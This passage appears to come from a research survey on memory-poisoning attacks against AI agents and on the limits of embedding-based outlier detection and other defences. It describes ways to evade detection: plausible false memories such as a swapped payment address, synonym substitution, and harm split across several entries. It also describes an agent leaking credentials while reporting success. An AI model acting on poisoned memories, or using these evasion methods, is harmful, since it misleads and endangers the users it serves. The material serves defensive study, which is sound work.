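TrustRAG was the most effective of the seven defences in *CamoDocs* against the new attack, but it can remove a large share of benign documents. The researchers measured this on HotpotQA and on NeoQA, a set of questions about invented news events. A language model can't have learned the NeoQA answers in training, so it depends on the documents it retrieves. These are the results with no attack:

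| | NeoQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieved documents removed | 91.5% | 12.8% |
| Accuracy without a defence | 29.1% | 49.1% |
| Accuracy with TrustRAG | 5.8% | 43.7% |
| Accuracy with no documents | 3.3% | 37.2% |

On NeoQA, the model did only slightly better with TrustRAG than with no documents at all. One likely reason is that articles about the same event resemble one another, as planted documents do. With the similarity cut-off raised to 0.99, TrustRAG still removed 63.9% of the documents, and accuracy rose only to 12.6%.

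Under the CamoDocs attack, TrustRAG removed 55.2% of documents on NeoQA, compared with 91.5% without an attack, and CamoDocs still succeeded for 23.3% of the questions. On HotpotQA, TrustRAG removed about a quarter of the documents during the attack, but about 94% of those that remained were poisoned, the same share as before the deletions.

A memory audit that used DBSCAN to delete tight clusters would carry the same risk as TrustRAG's k-means rule, though that rule is not one of the four detectors. A personal assistant is also closer to NeoQA than to HotpotQA, because the model may know from its training who wrote a famous song, but it can only learn the time of the user's dental appointment from memory.

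## Can an attacker write a memory that looks ordinary?

Most of the planted texts in these tests were unusual because they contained a trigger phrase, followed a template or matched one question very closely. Attackers can partly hide such texts by adding near-copies, slowly shifting the detector's baseline, or varying the wording as CamoDocs does. They don't need these methods for a plausible memory, because it reads like an ordinary memory and its embedding lies among ordinary ones.

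### The same sentence with a true and a false address

Suppose an assistant has stored the sentence "Send invoices to the accounts address", followed by a supplier's correct email address. An attacker plants the same sentence with a different address. The two texts have the same subject and nearly the same wording, so an encoder might give them a cosine similarity of 0.97, or a distance of about 0.24.

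By the triangle inequality, the distances from the true and false entries to any third memory can differ by at most 0.24. If the true entry is 0.66 from an older note about invoices, the false one is between 0.42 and 0.90 from that note, and may well be closer to it than the true one. A true but unusual memory, such as the note about the penicillin allergy, would get a higher outlier score than either address.

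Mahalanobis distance might magnify the small difference between the two addresses, but it would give the higher score to the one with the less typical spelling, which could easily be the true address.

If the supplier really did change its address, the honest memory could match the attacker's word for word, and every detector that uses only embeddings would give the two the same score. An embedding depends only on the text, so it can't show whether the supplier wants its invoices sent to that address or whether an attacker sent the message.

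*DriftGuard* includes an illustrative case in which an agent retrieves five memories before booking a flight. One is a harmless decoy that scores high on perplexity, relevance and model attention. Another looks routine but supplies an attacker's payment address. The agent uses that address and leaks the user's credentials while reporting a successful booking. A check based on perplexity, relevance and attention would have flagged the decoy instead of the poisoned memory. The case doesn't include outlier scores, but such scores also depend on a memory's content, not on what the agent does with it.

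### A limit on every detector

Let P be the distribution that poisoned entries come from, and Q the distribution of benign entries. A detector flags some set A of possible texts. Its detection rate is P(A), the probability that a poisoned entry falls in that set, and its false-alarm rate is Q(A). The total variation distance between the two distributions is the largest difference that any set can produce:

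TV(P, Q) = maximum over all sets A of |P(A) − Q(A)|.

The distance is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. The maximum covers every possible set, including the one the detector flags, so

detection rate − false-alarm rate ≤ TV(P, Q).

Embedding the texts can't raise this limit. A detector that works on embeddings flags a region of the embedding space, and the texts whose embeddings fall in that region form a set A, so the same limit applies. Embedding can lower the limit, because the detector can't distinguish two texts with the same embedding.

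The distance also limits the AUROC, to at most ½ + TV − TV²/2:

| Total variation distance | Highest possible detection rate at 1% false alarms | Highest possible AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 11% | 0.595 |
| 0.3 | 31% | 0.755 |
| 0.5 | 51% | 0.875 |
| 0.9 | 91% | 0.995 |

At a distance of 0.1, even the best possible detector would raise about 18 false alarms for every poisoned entry it caught in a store with 1,000 benign entries and 5 poisoned ones.

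Most detectors do worse than the limit. Gowda estimated how far apart the query-aware scores of poisoned and benign entries lie, measured in standard deviations (ρ) and assuming that both are Gaussian. For such scores, the total variation distance is 2Φ(ρ/2) − 1, where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. A threshold with 1% false alarms catches a share Φ(ρ − 2.33) of the poison. This gives:

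| Attack | ρ | Distance between the scores | Limit at 1% false alarms | Caught by a threshold at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MINJA | 1.93 | 0.67 | 68% | 35% |
| AgentPoison, ordinary queries | 1.59 | 0.57 | 58% | 23% |
| InjecMEM | 1.27 | 0.47 | 48% | 15% |

More calibration data would not remove the overlap. Gowda shows that if half the entries are poisoned, even the ideal threshold misclassifies a share Φ(−ρ/2) of all entries, which is about 17% for MINJA and 26% for InjecMEM. None of these attacks was designed to imitate ordinary memories, so one that was should be even harder to detect.

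The total variation distance between poisoned and benign entries can still be large when each poisoned entry looks ordinary. Suppose 1% of benign entries are notes about changed payment details, and an attacker plants only notes of that kind. Each planted note might be indistinguishable from a benign one, but the distance is at least 0.99, because a rule that flags all such notes would flag every poisoned entry and only 1% of benign entries. An unsupervised detector has no basis for flagging that subject in particular. A developer who knows what attackers are after could write the rule by hand, but it would also flag every benign note about changed payment details.

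### Judging many entries together

The limit applies to entries judged one at a time. Several entries from the same attacker can be easier to detect as a group, because small differences add up.

If scores are Gaussian and the total variation distance between ordinary and poisoned entries' scores is 0.1, poisoned entries score only 0.25 standard deviations higher on average. A threshold with a 1% false-alarm rate then catches 1.9% of individual poisoned entries. Averaging the scores of n independent entries reduces the random variation by a factor of √n but leaves the difference in means unchanged. At the same false-alarm rate, a test of the average detects a group of 20 poisoned entries 11% of the time and a group of 100 about 57% of the time.

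To get this benefit, the defender has to know which entries belong together, for example because they all came from one email address. Unpoisoned entries in the group quickly weaken the test. If only 10 of the 100 entries are poisoned, the average shifts a tenth as much, and the detection rate falls back to 1.9%.

Gowda points out that a batch test doesn't match the conditions of a write-time detector, which has to accept or reject each entry as it arrives. A batch test also doesn't help against an attacker who needs only one entry, as in the office-assistant example.

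### Why poison has to stay near the queries

An attacker has less freedom against a query-aware detector, because moving a poisoned entry away from the targeted queries lowers its outlier score but also makes it harder to retrieve.

Gowda turned this argument into what the paper calls a gradient coupling theorem. In its simplest form, the detector scores an entry by its highest cosine similarity to any recent query:

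1. Let e be the entry's embedding and q the embedding of the closest query, both of length one. The detector's score is e·q.
2. If that query is also the attacker's target, the agent ranks the entry by the same number, e·q.
3. On the sphere of unit vectors, both numbers rise fastest in the direction q − (e·q)e.
4. Any small movement of e that lowers the outlier score therefore lowers the retrieval similarity by the same amount.

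The result is exact only for the highest similarity. A weaker version holds for Gowda's detector, which averages the highest and the mean similarity. Under an assumption about how these two similarities change together, any small movement that lowers the combined score also lowers the highest similarity, though not necessarily by the same amount. Gowda reports that the assumption held for all six encoders tested.

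An attacker can make a poisoned entry less similar to the query and still have it retrieved. If the agent retrieves five memories, the entry only has to be more similar to the query than the fifth most similar benign memory. Suppose that memory has a similarity of 0.60. A detector that flags anything above 0.55 catches every poisoned entry that could be retrieved, but one that flags only entries above 0.70 misses those between 0.60 and 0.70.

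The range is wider for subjects that the store hardly covers, and a personal store has many of these. If the fifth-best benign memory has a similarity of only 0.35, a poisoned entry at 0.45 reaches the model's context and scores below both thresholds.

### Why detectors that ignore queries don't benefit

The four unsupervised detectors compare entries only with one another, so an entry's score doesn't necessarily rise as the entry gets closer to a query. Gowda proves that an attacker can evade any detector whose score doesn't rise steadily with retrieval similarity, at some settings of the retrieval and detection thresholds. At those settings, the attacker could move an embedding continuously to a point that is similar enough to the query to be retrieved and scores low enough to pass.

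The geometry leaves plenty of room for this. Suppose a benign memory has a similarity of 0.70 to a query, and a poisoned entry has a similarity of 0.75 to the same query. The similarity between the two memories can then be anything from

0.70 × 0.75 − √(1 − 0.70²) × √(1 − 0.75²) ≈ 0.05

to, with a plus sign in place of the minus, about 0.997. The poisoned entry could be 1.38 from the benign memory or only 0.07 from it, and the agent would rank it the same. With 384-dimensional embeddings, fixing the similarity to one query still leaves 382 dimensions in which the entry can move.

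An attacker can't write text for every point in the embedding space. But the most natural way to write a retrievable memory is to imitate a benign one that answers the same query. This also brings the entry close to benign memories, so it can look more ordinary to these detectors.

### The synonym test

The coupling theorem covers small, continuous movements of an embedding, but a real attacker changes words. Gowda tested word changes by replacing some words in the poisoned entries with synonyms, assuming the attacker knew the detector's threshold. After about four or five replacements per entry, 80% to 100% of the entries escaped detection, and retrieval success did not fall for any of the three attacks.

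Much of the poison had already escaped without any changes. The first column below comes from the main comparison of defences, at the same threshold setting of κ = 2:

| Attack | Undetected before | Undetected after | Change in similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentPoison | 100% | 100% | −0.01 |
| MINJA | 60% | 80% | −0.02 |
| InjecMEM | 80% | 100% | −0.01 |

If the two tests used the same entries, the substitutions hid two more of the 10 MINJA entries and three more of the 15 InjecMEM entries. The AgentPoison row probably refers to ordinary queries, with which the detector had caught none of the AgentPoison entries even before the substitutions.

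The tiny changes in similarity also suggest a smaller effect than the headline figure. Gowda proves that if each substitution moves the embedding by at most ε, then r substitutions change both the retrieval similarity and the outlier score by at most rε, here about 0.02. An entry that scored 0.10 above the threshold would still be far above it, so synonyms could hide only entries that were already close to the threshold. The entries kept their rank in the search results because losing 0.02 in similarity rarely makes an entry rank below another memory.

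The 80% detection rate for MINJA in the comparison of outlier detectors doesn't contradict this result, because the entries there contained no substitutions.

The results also conflict with a certificate that Gowda derives from the coupling argument, and this conflict is harder to resolve. The certificate guarantees that the detector will flag any entry whose similarity to the targeted query exceeds that of every benign memory by a large enough margin. For MINJA after the substitutions, the required margin was 0.08 and the reported margin was 0.13, yet 80% of the entries escaped detection. The reported margin may be an average that many entries fell short of.

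The proof also assumes that the similarity of the query's best benign match is close to the detection threshold. If the store has few entries on a subject, that match might have a similarity of 0.30. A poisoned entry at 0.43 would then exceed it by 0.13 and still fall below the threshold of 0.482 that Gowda measured for ordinary queries.

A modified detector that also compares sequences of characters caught 40% of the altered InjecMEM entries, up from zero, and 60% of the unaltered ones, up from 20%. Synonyms have different letters even when their embeddings are close, so this check uses information that the encoder largely discards. It would not help detect a plausible memory whose wording is ordinary from the start.

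### False facts about the user

Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, studied an attack in which an assistant reads a document and saves a false statement about its user. They call it sleeper memory poisoning, because the statement has no effect until it comes up in a later conversation. The attacker controls only the document and can't see the memory store. Their examples include a memory that the user prefers a certain brand of drink and a more dangerous one that the user always wants exported files uploaded to a particular server.

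The researchers built 700 pairs of a document and a target memory from 15 kinds of source, including news articles, legal filings and code. They counted an attack as successful only if the saved memory had the intended meaning. The storage rate reached 99.8% with GPT-5.5 and 95% with Kimi-K2.6. Other models had lower rates, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved only 15 of the 200 memories meant to influence its actions.

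For systems in which a separate program manages the memory, Pulipaka and colleagues combined the rates for storage, retrieval and use. By this combined measure, the attacker's intended behaviour occurred in 41.0% to 73.9% of conversation tests, depending on the model, and in up to 66% of tests in which the agent carried out a related task. They also report a range of 60% to 89%, but it is unclear what this range measures. They describe it in the abstract as the share of retrieved memories that led to the intended action, and in the introduction as the retrieval rate.

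These figures don't measure how unusual the memories' embeddings were. But the instructions that cause the assistant to save the memory stay in the document, and the store receives only a short statement about the user. The assistant or its memory manager writes that statement, as it writes the genuine ones, so differences in style largely disappear. The embedding of a false drink preference would probably be close to those of the user's real food and drink preferences.

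A detector might do better if it embedded the document before the assistant processed it, but it would then need a baseline of ordinary documents instead of memories. A query-aware detector might also do better in some cases, because the researchers could raise a target memory's score by rewording it to be closer to likely queries.

Dormant memories can do at least as much harm as memories that contain explicit hijacking instructions. *DriftGuard* compared the two in tests of undefended agents. On one benchmark, the dormant memories succeeded 77.4% of the time, against 46.7% for the explicit ones. On two others, the rates were 23.4% against 21.5% and 35.8% against 26.1%. The two attacks differ in more than how obvious they are, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of plausibility.

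### Harm split over several memories

An attacker can also split up the harmful content so that no single memory contains it, as in the MemCollusion attack listed in *DriftGuard*. For example, the attacker might write in one memory that a company now pays its suppliers through a new portal, give the portal's address in another, and write in a third that small payments no longer need confirmation, all things an honest colleague could write.

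In principle, every fragment could come from the same distribution as the benign entries. The total variation distance between single fragments and benign entries would then be zero, and no detector that judged entries separately could beat chance. The combination of fragments could still be unusual, just as two coins that each look fair could always land on the same side.

Finding a harmful combination of memories is difficult because a store of 300 memories contains 44,850 pairs and about 4.5 million groups of three. The memories in the combination also don't have to resemble one another, so they may not form a cluster. Yang and colleagues cite results from another benchmark in which write-time filters admitted records that became harmful only when the agent retrieved them together or met a later trigger.

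Testing how each memory affects the agent's behaviour doesn't fully solve the problem either. DriftGuard learns from experiments that neutralise one retrieved memory at a time, and its developers acknowledge that this misses interactions between memories.

### What rewriting removes

A memory system that rewrites what it saves can disable an attack that depends on exact wording, as Mem0 did with AgentPoison. Stores that kept the original text remained fully exposed in Gowda's tests. Yang and colleagues suggest that rewriting may also explain why Mem0 stored their poison less often than the other systems did, since it may drop some of the detail when it extracts facts from each session.

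Rewriting therefore tends to remove the entries that an outlier detector has the best chance of finding. A machine-optimised string is unusual to both a language model and an encoder, and it may not survive a summary. A false fact in plain language usually does survive, because summaries are meant to preserve facts. If a detector runs after rewriting, there may be fewer poisoned entries left, but they are likely to be harder to find.

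Some optimised attacks also survive. *MemPoison*, an attack separate from the benchmark of the same name, plants a trigger and a harmful statement through conversation. The trigger resembles a name, and memory systems tend to copy names unchanged. The statement ties the trigger to the harmful content so that the system saves both in one entry. The attack succeeded up to 95% of the time.

These entries pass the memory system's selection, but their embeddings are unusual. The researchers placed texts containing the trigger in a tight cluster away from the benign ones so that normal queries would not retrieve them, which is all the researchers mean by "stealth". As with AgentPoison, a single such entry would be isolated, while several could mask one another.

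Using a trigger for precise control thus tends to make an entry stand out more. The false facts that Pulipaka and colleagues studied don't need a trigger, because ordinary queries on the subject retrieve them.

### How agents spread poison in their own words

The text that reaches the store may also contain much more than the poison. In MemoryDojo, a benchmark by Yang and colleagues, the record of a session includes the user's request, the agent's messages, its tool calls and their results. The poison is added to one of those results. If a memory system embeds a long record as a single vector, most of the text that vector represents is legitimate.

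A rough calculation shows how strong this dilution can be. Treat the embedding of a record as the average of its sentence embeddings, and suppose that 19 honest sentences all point the same way while one poisoned sentence is at right angles to them. The cosine similarity between the records with and without the poison is

19 / √(19² + 1²) ≈ 0.999.

A detector that examines only whole-session embeddings could miss even a crude instruction, although real encoders don't simply average sentences. A system that splits the record into separate facts would avoid this problem.

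Agents also copy retrieved poison into new records. To study stronger attacks, Yang and colleagues also had a language model adapt the poison to each memory system. The table gives the share of poisoned retrievals that included an entry written or altered after the original session, along with the share of later tasks in which the agent acted on the poison:

| Memory system | Retrievals with later copies, original poison | Retrievals with later copies, adapted poison | Tasks affected, original poison | Tasks affected, adapted poison |
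|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 39.7% | 62.8% | 21.0% | 44.0% |
| Graphiti | 18.2% | 37.3% | 7.8% | 9.3% |
| Letta | 22.7% | 53.5% | 15.3% | 46.3% |
| Mem0 | 21.9% | 46.1% | 7.9% | 21.0% |
| Memora | 37.7% | 52.3% | 20.4% | 29.8% |

The adapted poison spread further in all five systems, though not mainly because it was stored more often. A-MEM stored it about as often as before and retrieved it only slightly more often, but the agent acted on it in 47.1% of the tasks in which it appeared, up from 23.4%. Yang and colleagues suggest that repeating an instruction across several memories can make it look like an established requirement.

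These later copies are hard for an outlier detector to catch. The agent writes them while doing the user's real work, so they share the subject, format and vocabulary of its legitimate records. They can also go undetected when a defender keeps a separate baseline for each source. If the system labels a copy as the agent's own work, the detector will compare it with the agent's other records rather than with the emails or web pages the poison came from.

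## What can an outlier score add to other checks?

Other defences use information that an entry's embedding doesn't contain, such as who wrote the entry or what the agent does without it. An outlier score is worth adding to them only if it finds poisoned entries that they miss or reduces the work they require.

### Who wrote the entry

*SMSR* (Sharma, 2026) describes a defence that checks whether each entry came through the agent's normal write path. A trusted server computes a signature from the entry's text, its session, the time and a secret key. When the agent searches its memory, it ignores any entry without a valid signature. If an attacker breaks into the database but doesn't have the key, the agent won't use any entries they add.

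Sharma tested this on a fictional company's assistant, with 15 questions about policies such as expense limits. Unsigned false policies succeeded 93% to 100% of the time without a defence and never with signature checks. Checking a signature takes less than a microsecond.

An outlier score adds nothing against attacks that signatures would stop. These include AgentPoison, one of the attacks with the most unusual embeddings.

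An entry can have a valid signature and still be false. When a legitimate user submitted the false policy, the server signed it, and the attack again succeeded 93% to 100% of the time. The office assistant would also sign the colleague's false email address, because the assistant itself saved that entry.

For these cases, SMSR retrieves 20 entries instead of 5, draws five random samples of 5 from them, and has the agent answer once from each sample. A model judge labels the answers, and SMSR selects the most common label. If one of the 20 entries is poisoned, each sample has a 25% chance of including it. The false answer is selected only if it comes from at least three of the five samples. This would happen 10.4% of the time if the agent gave the false answer whenever its sample included the poisoned entry, so 10.4% is the upper limit. The measured rate was 8.0%. With three poisoned entries,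 the limit rises to 68.4%.

This takes ten model calls per query instead of one, and accuracy on ordinary questions fell from 90% to 85%. The judge labels answers "correct", "malicious" or "neither". The questions are about an invented company's policies, so the judge could hardly assign these labels without knowing the right answers. In real use, a judge might only be able to group answers that agree.

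Sharma also tested a filter that combined a keyword blacklist, an entropy measure and a check for semantic anomalies. With the filter, the unsigned attack failed in at most one more of the 15 scenarios than with no defence. The filter, including its anomaly check, stopped none of the false policies that Sharma wrote in fluent company prose to evade it. But the store held only ten genuine policies, too few to establish what is normal.

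An outlier detector may benefit more from signatures than it adds to them, because an attacker with database access can't shift the detector's baseline if the defender calibrates it only on signed entries.

### How entries arrived

Attackers who plant several entries often do so from one account within a short time. Deshmukh, Das and Kiran (2026), in *MemShield*, look for this pattern among the k entries that a query retrieves. They compute three numbers:

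- the share of pairs written within a set time of each other,
- 1 minus the number of different writers divided by k, and
- the largest share of entries from the same context, such as one session.

In the paper's example, a search returns four entries. One account wrote three of them within four seconds in one session, and the fourth is a genuine definition. A logistic formula combines the three numbers, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.75, into a score of 0.91, which is above the threshold of 0.78.

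If the score is below the threshold, a language model judges each entry from its text, writer, time and context. The defender sets the judge's threshold with the conformal rule, here using 30 clean batches of retrieved entries.

Across 48 combinations of language model, encoder and dataset, the metadata score alone detected 99% of poisoned batches, compared with 38% for the judge alone. One judge, Mistral-7B, rated so many clean entries as malicious that its threshold rose to the maximum and it never flagged anything. The score and judge together also detected 99%, so the judge added almost nothing in these tests.

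*MemShield* states in its abstract that the system's false-alarm rate stays within a bound of 8.2%, but the measured average was 9.6%. The bound covers only the judge, and the metadata score also causes false alarms. With Mistral-7B, the judge flagged nothing, but the false-alarm rate was still 6.4%.

The metadata score could complement an outlier score because each can catch entries the other misses. Near-copies that mask one another in the embedding space are easy for the metadata score to catch if they arrive together. A single planted entry, a case Deshmukh and colleagues exclude, leaves no such pattern, but an outlier score can flag it if it lies far from the other memories. Neither score would catch a single planted entry that is plausible.

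An attacker can also hide the pattern. Changing the writer of each entry reduced detection to 73%, and evading all three measures reduced it to 47%.

False alarms may be the larger problem in a personal store. Suppose a user tells an assistant four things about a trip within a minute. The entries share a writer, a time and a session, so the three numbers are 1, 0.75 and 1, all higher than in the poisoned example. The tests used question-answering and code datasets, so they don't show how often this would happen with real memories.

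Deshmukh and colleagues left out a fourth measure, the average similarity of the retrieved entries, because the search already ranks by similarity. That is a reasonable argument against using the average, but Jiao and colleagues found that distances between individual retrieved documents could still reveal a tight group of poisoned ones.

### What related memories imply

A poisoned entry can look harmless on its own, so *A-MemGuard* has the agent reason from several related memories separately and looks for a line of reasoning that conflicts with the others. It also draws a lesson from each failure it detects and saves it in a second memory, which the agent consults before later actions.

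This check can find differences that barely show in the embeddings. The supplier's true and false email addresses had a cosine similarity of 0.97, but they would send an invoice to different people. If three older memories contain the true address, it has the majority. If there is only one memory of each, the check finds a conflict but has no majority to resolve it. If the false address is the only one in the store, the check finds no conflict. An honest change of address, however, conflicts with every older memory of the address.

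*A-MemGuard* reports that its defence cut attack success by over 95%. Other researchers, who adapted it to their own tests to compare it with their own defences, found smaller reductions. In *DriftGuard*'s tests, it cut attack success by 60% to 85%. In *Forgetting is Not Always Bad* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2026), it reduced MINJA's success on one hospital dataset from 90.7% to 14.4%, but AgentPoison's only from 100% to 65.2%.

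Sharma's version did better, with 3.8% of attacks succeeding. It compared the agent's answer with the model's answer given without memories, and used the answer given without memories if the two differed. The model had no information about the fictional company, so the check always caught the false policy. The check would presumably reject a true policy for the same reason.

Embeddings are useful here for finding the most similar memories, which are the ones worth comparing. But a memory with a very close neighbour usually gets a low outlier score, so if the defence compared only the entries with the highest scores, it would probably never examine the two addresses.

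### What changes without the entry

A defender can also remove a memory and see whether the agent behaves differently, as the MemAudit tool does. Tan and colleagues tested the tool's replays and its contradiction score, which they call a structural anomaly score, separately against MINJA. These are the attack success rates with GPT-4o:

| Task | Before the audit | Replay only | Anomaly score only | Both |
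|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 70.0% | 32.0% | 46.0% | 0.0% |
| Shopping | 83.3% | 48.3% | 47.2% | 0.0% |

The anomaly score helps because replay removes only one memory at a time. If two poisoned memories cause the same harm, removing either one leaves the other to cause it, so neither appears responsible.

MemAudit's score is almost the reverse of an outlier score, so these results don't support outlier detection. For each neighbour of a memory, it multiplies the pair's similarity by how strongly a language model rates their contradiction, and then adds up the products. An isolated memory therefore scores near zero. The note about the penicillin allergy would score low until an attacker added a note saying that the user can take penicillin, and then both would score high. The score exposes this conflict, which distance-based detectors miss because they make both notes look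 ordinary, but it can't show which note is true.

The results also depend heavily on how the tool weights its two parts. In the question-answering task with GPT-4o, a weight of 0.6 on replay reduced attack success to zero, but 0.4 left it at 34% and 0.8 at 29%. A defender would have to find a good weight without knowing which memories are poisoned. The audit also needs a harmful event to replay, and 20 such events with five retrieved memories each require 100 replays.

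*DriftGuard* does the replays in advance. It runs recorded tasks with and without the suspicious content of each retrieved memory, and checks whether the agent's next action changes, an attack or policy violation disappears, or a failed task succeeds. It then trains a 7-billion-parameter language model to predict these effects before the agent acts. When the model predicts a high risk, a second model rewrites the memory.

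On MPBench, the trained model detected 55% of the harmful memories at a 10% false-alarm rate, compared with 40% for the best general-purpose model tested. About 4% of the memories were harmful, so roughly one in five flagged memories would be harmful. Poisoned memories counted as harmful only if they changed the agent's behaviour.

Much of the information came from the agent's situation. On AgentPoison, the AUROC fell from 0.94 to 0.86 when the model was given only the task and the memories, not what the agent had done so far. An embedding of the memory alone contains even less information because it also leaves out the task.

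The developers also compared the cost of several defences. The attack in the first column plants dormant memories, as in the study by Pulipaka and colleagues, and the costs come from a separate set of 100 tasks:

| Defence | Attack success | Extra time per task | Extra tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.4% | 0 | 0 |
| SMSR's sampling idea, without signatures | 52.7% | 17.2 s | 1,842 |
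| Language model that reads each memory | 13.9% | 8.5 s | 3,127 |
| A-MemGuard | 11.7% | 6.2 s | 2,603 |
| DriftGuard | 3.3% | 1.5 s | 986 |

These figures leave out the replays needed to train DriftGuard. The comparison doesn't include an embedding outlier detector, so it can't show whether one would catch any of the remaining attacks.

### How an embedding reacts to noise

The defence by Liu and colleagues, called DREAM, comes closest to using an outlier score. It adds random noise to every stored embedding v, producing a shifted version ṽ, and adds three terms:

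R = s + sigmoid((s − cos(ṽ, v̄))/τ) + exp(2(s − 1)), with s = cos(ṽ, v).

Here v̄ is the mean embedding of the store, τ is a constant, and the sigmoid function converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. A memory looks suspicious if R is low, and DREAM then gradually reduces its weight in searches.

Liu and colleagues expected poisoned memories to be less stable under noise, but found that s overlapped heavily between poisoned and benign memories. This overlap should occur when all embeddings have the same length, because the noise is equally strong in every direction. The distribution of s then doesn't depend on an embedding's direction. When lengths differ, s mostly measures length.

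The third term always rises with s, so it ranks memories in the same order as s does and adds no new evidence. Only the second term compares a memory with the rest of the store. When embeddings have equal length, this term makes memories near the centre look more suspicious, whereas a detector based on distance from the mean flags memories far from the mean.

DREAM nevertheless reduced AgentPoison's success rate on the same hospital dataset from 100% to 2.1%. It is unclear how much the noise test contributed. The attack succeeded 3.7% of the time when DREAM used only the first term and 2.1% with only the second, but 77.0% with both.

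Some of the improvement may come from another part of DREAM, a usefulness score that depends on whether the agent retrieves a memory in successful tasks. Memories with low usefulness lose weight even if they pass the noise test. If a penicillin note started with zero usefulness and the agent never retrieved it, the note would lose about 98% of its weight in ten rounds at the published settings.

### Sending the highest scores to a judge

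An outlier score could also save money by choosing which entries a slower check examines. Suppose a store holds 995 benign entries and 5 poisoned ones. The defender sends the 50 entries with the highest outlier scores, the top 5%, to a model judge that detects 90% of the poisoned entries it reads and wrongly flags 5% of the benign ones. Assume that two of the five poisoned entries are among those 50:

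| | Judge calls | Poisoned entries caught, on average | Benign entries flagged, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge reads the top 50 | 50 | 1.8 of 5 | 2.4 |
| Judge reads every entry | 1,000 | 4.5 of 5 | 50 |

The first stage saves 950 calls and prevents most of the false alarms. But the judge never examines three of the five poisoned entries, so even a perfect judge could catch only two. The overall detection rate is the product of the two stages' rates, here 40% × 90% = 36%. If the poisoned entries were plausible memories that the outlier score ranked at random, only 5% of them would reach the judge.

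The defender could instead have the judge read every entry and use the score only to decide the order. A bad score then delays detection but doesn't prevent it. On average, the number of benign entries that the judge reads before a given poisoned one is

(1 − AUROC) × 995.

With the AUROCs Gowda measured for MINJA, this is about 304 entries for Mahalanobis distance and 86 for Gowda's query-aware score, compared with 498 in random order.

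Ordering entries by outlier score helps most when the reviewer is a person. At half a minute per entry, reading the whole store would take more than eight hours. If the reviewer stops after 50 entries, the score acts as a filter again, and the same three poisoned entries stay in memory.

MemShield avoids this problem because its judge examines every batch that the first stage doesn't flag, but this also limits how many judge calls the first stage can save. Deshmukh and colleagues report 67.8% fewer judge calls, but two-thirds of their test batches were poisoned. If 1% were poisoned and the first stage wrongly flagged 5% of the clean ones, it would save only about 6% of the calls. In a mostly benign store, the judge can run much less often only if it skips entries that the first stage doesn't flag.

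The source of an entry may be a better basis for deciding what to skip. The store in the earlier example had 240 memories from conversations, 50 from email and 10 from web pages. Sending all the email and web entries to the judge takes 60 calls and includes those with ordinary embeddings. If the agent copies a poisoned entry, the copy would need the same source label as the original, or it would not be reviewed. The judge could then read the 60 entries in order of outlier score.
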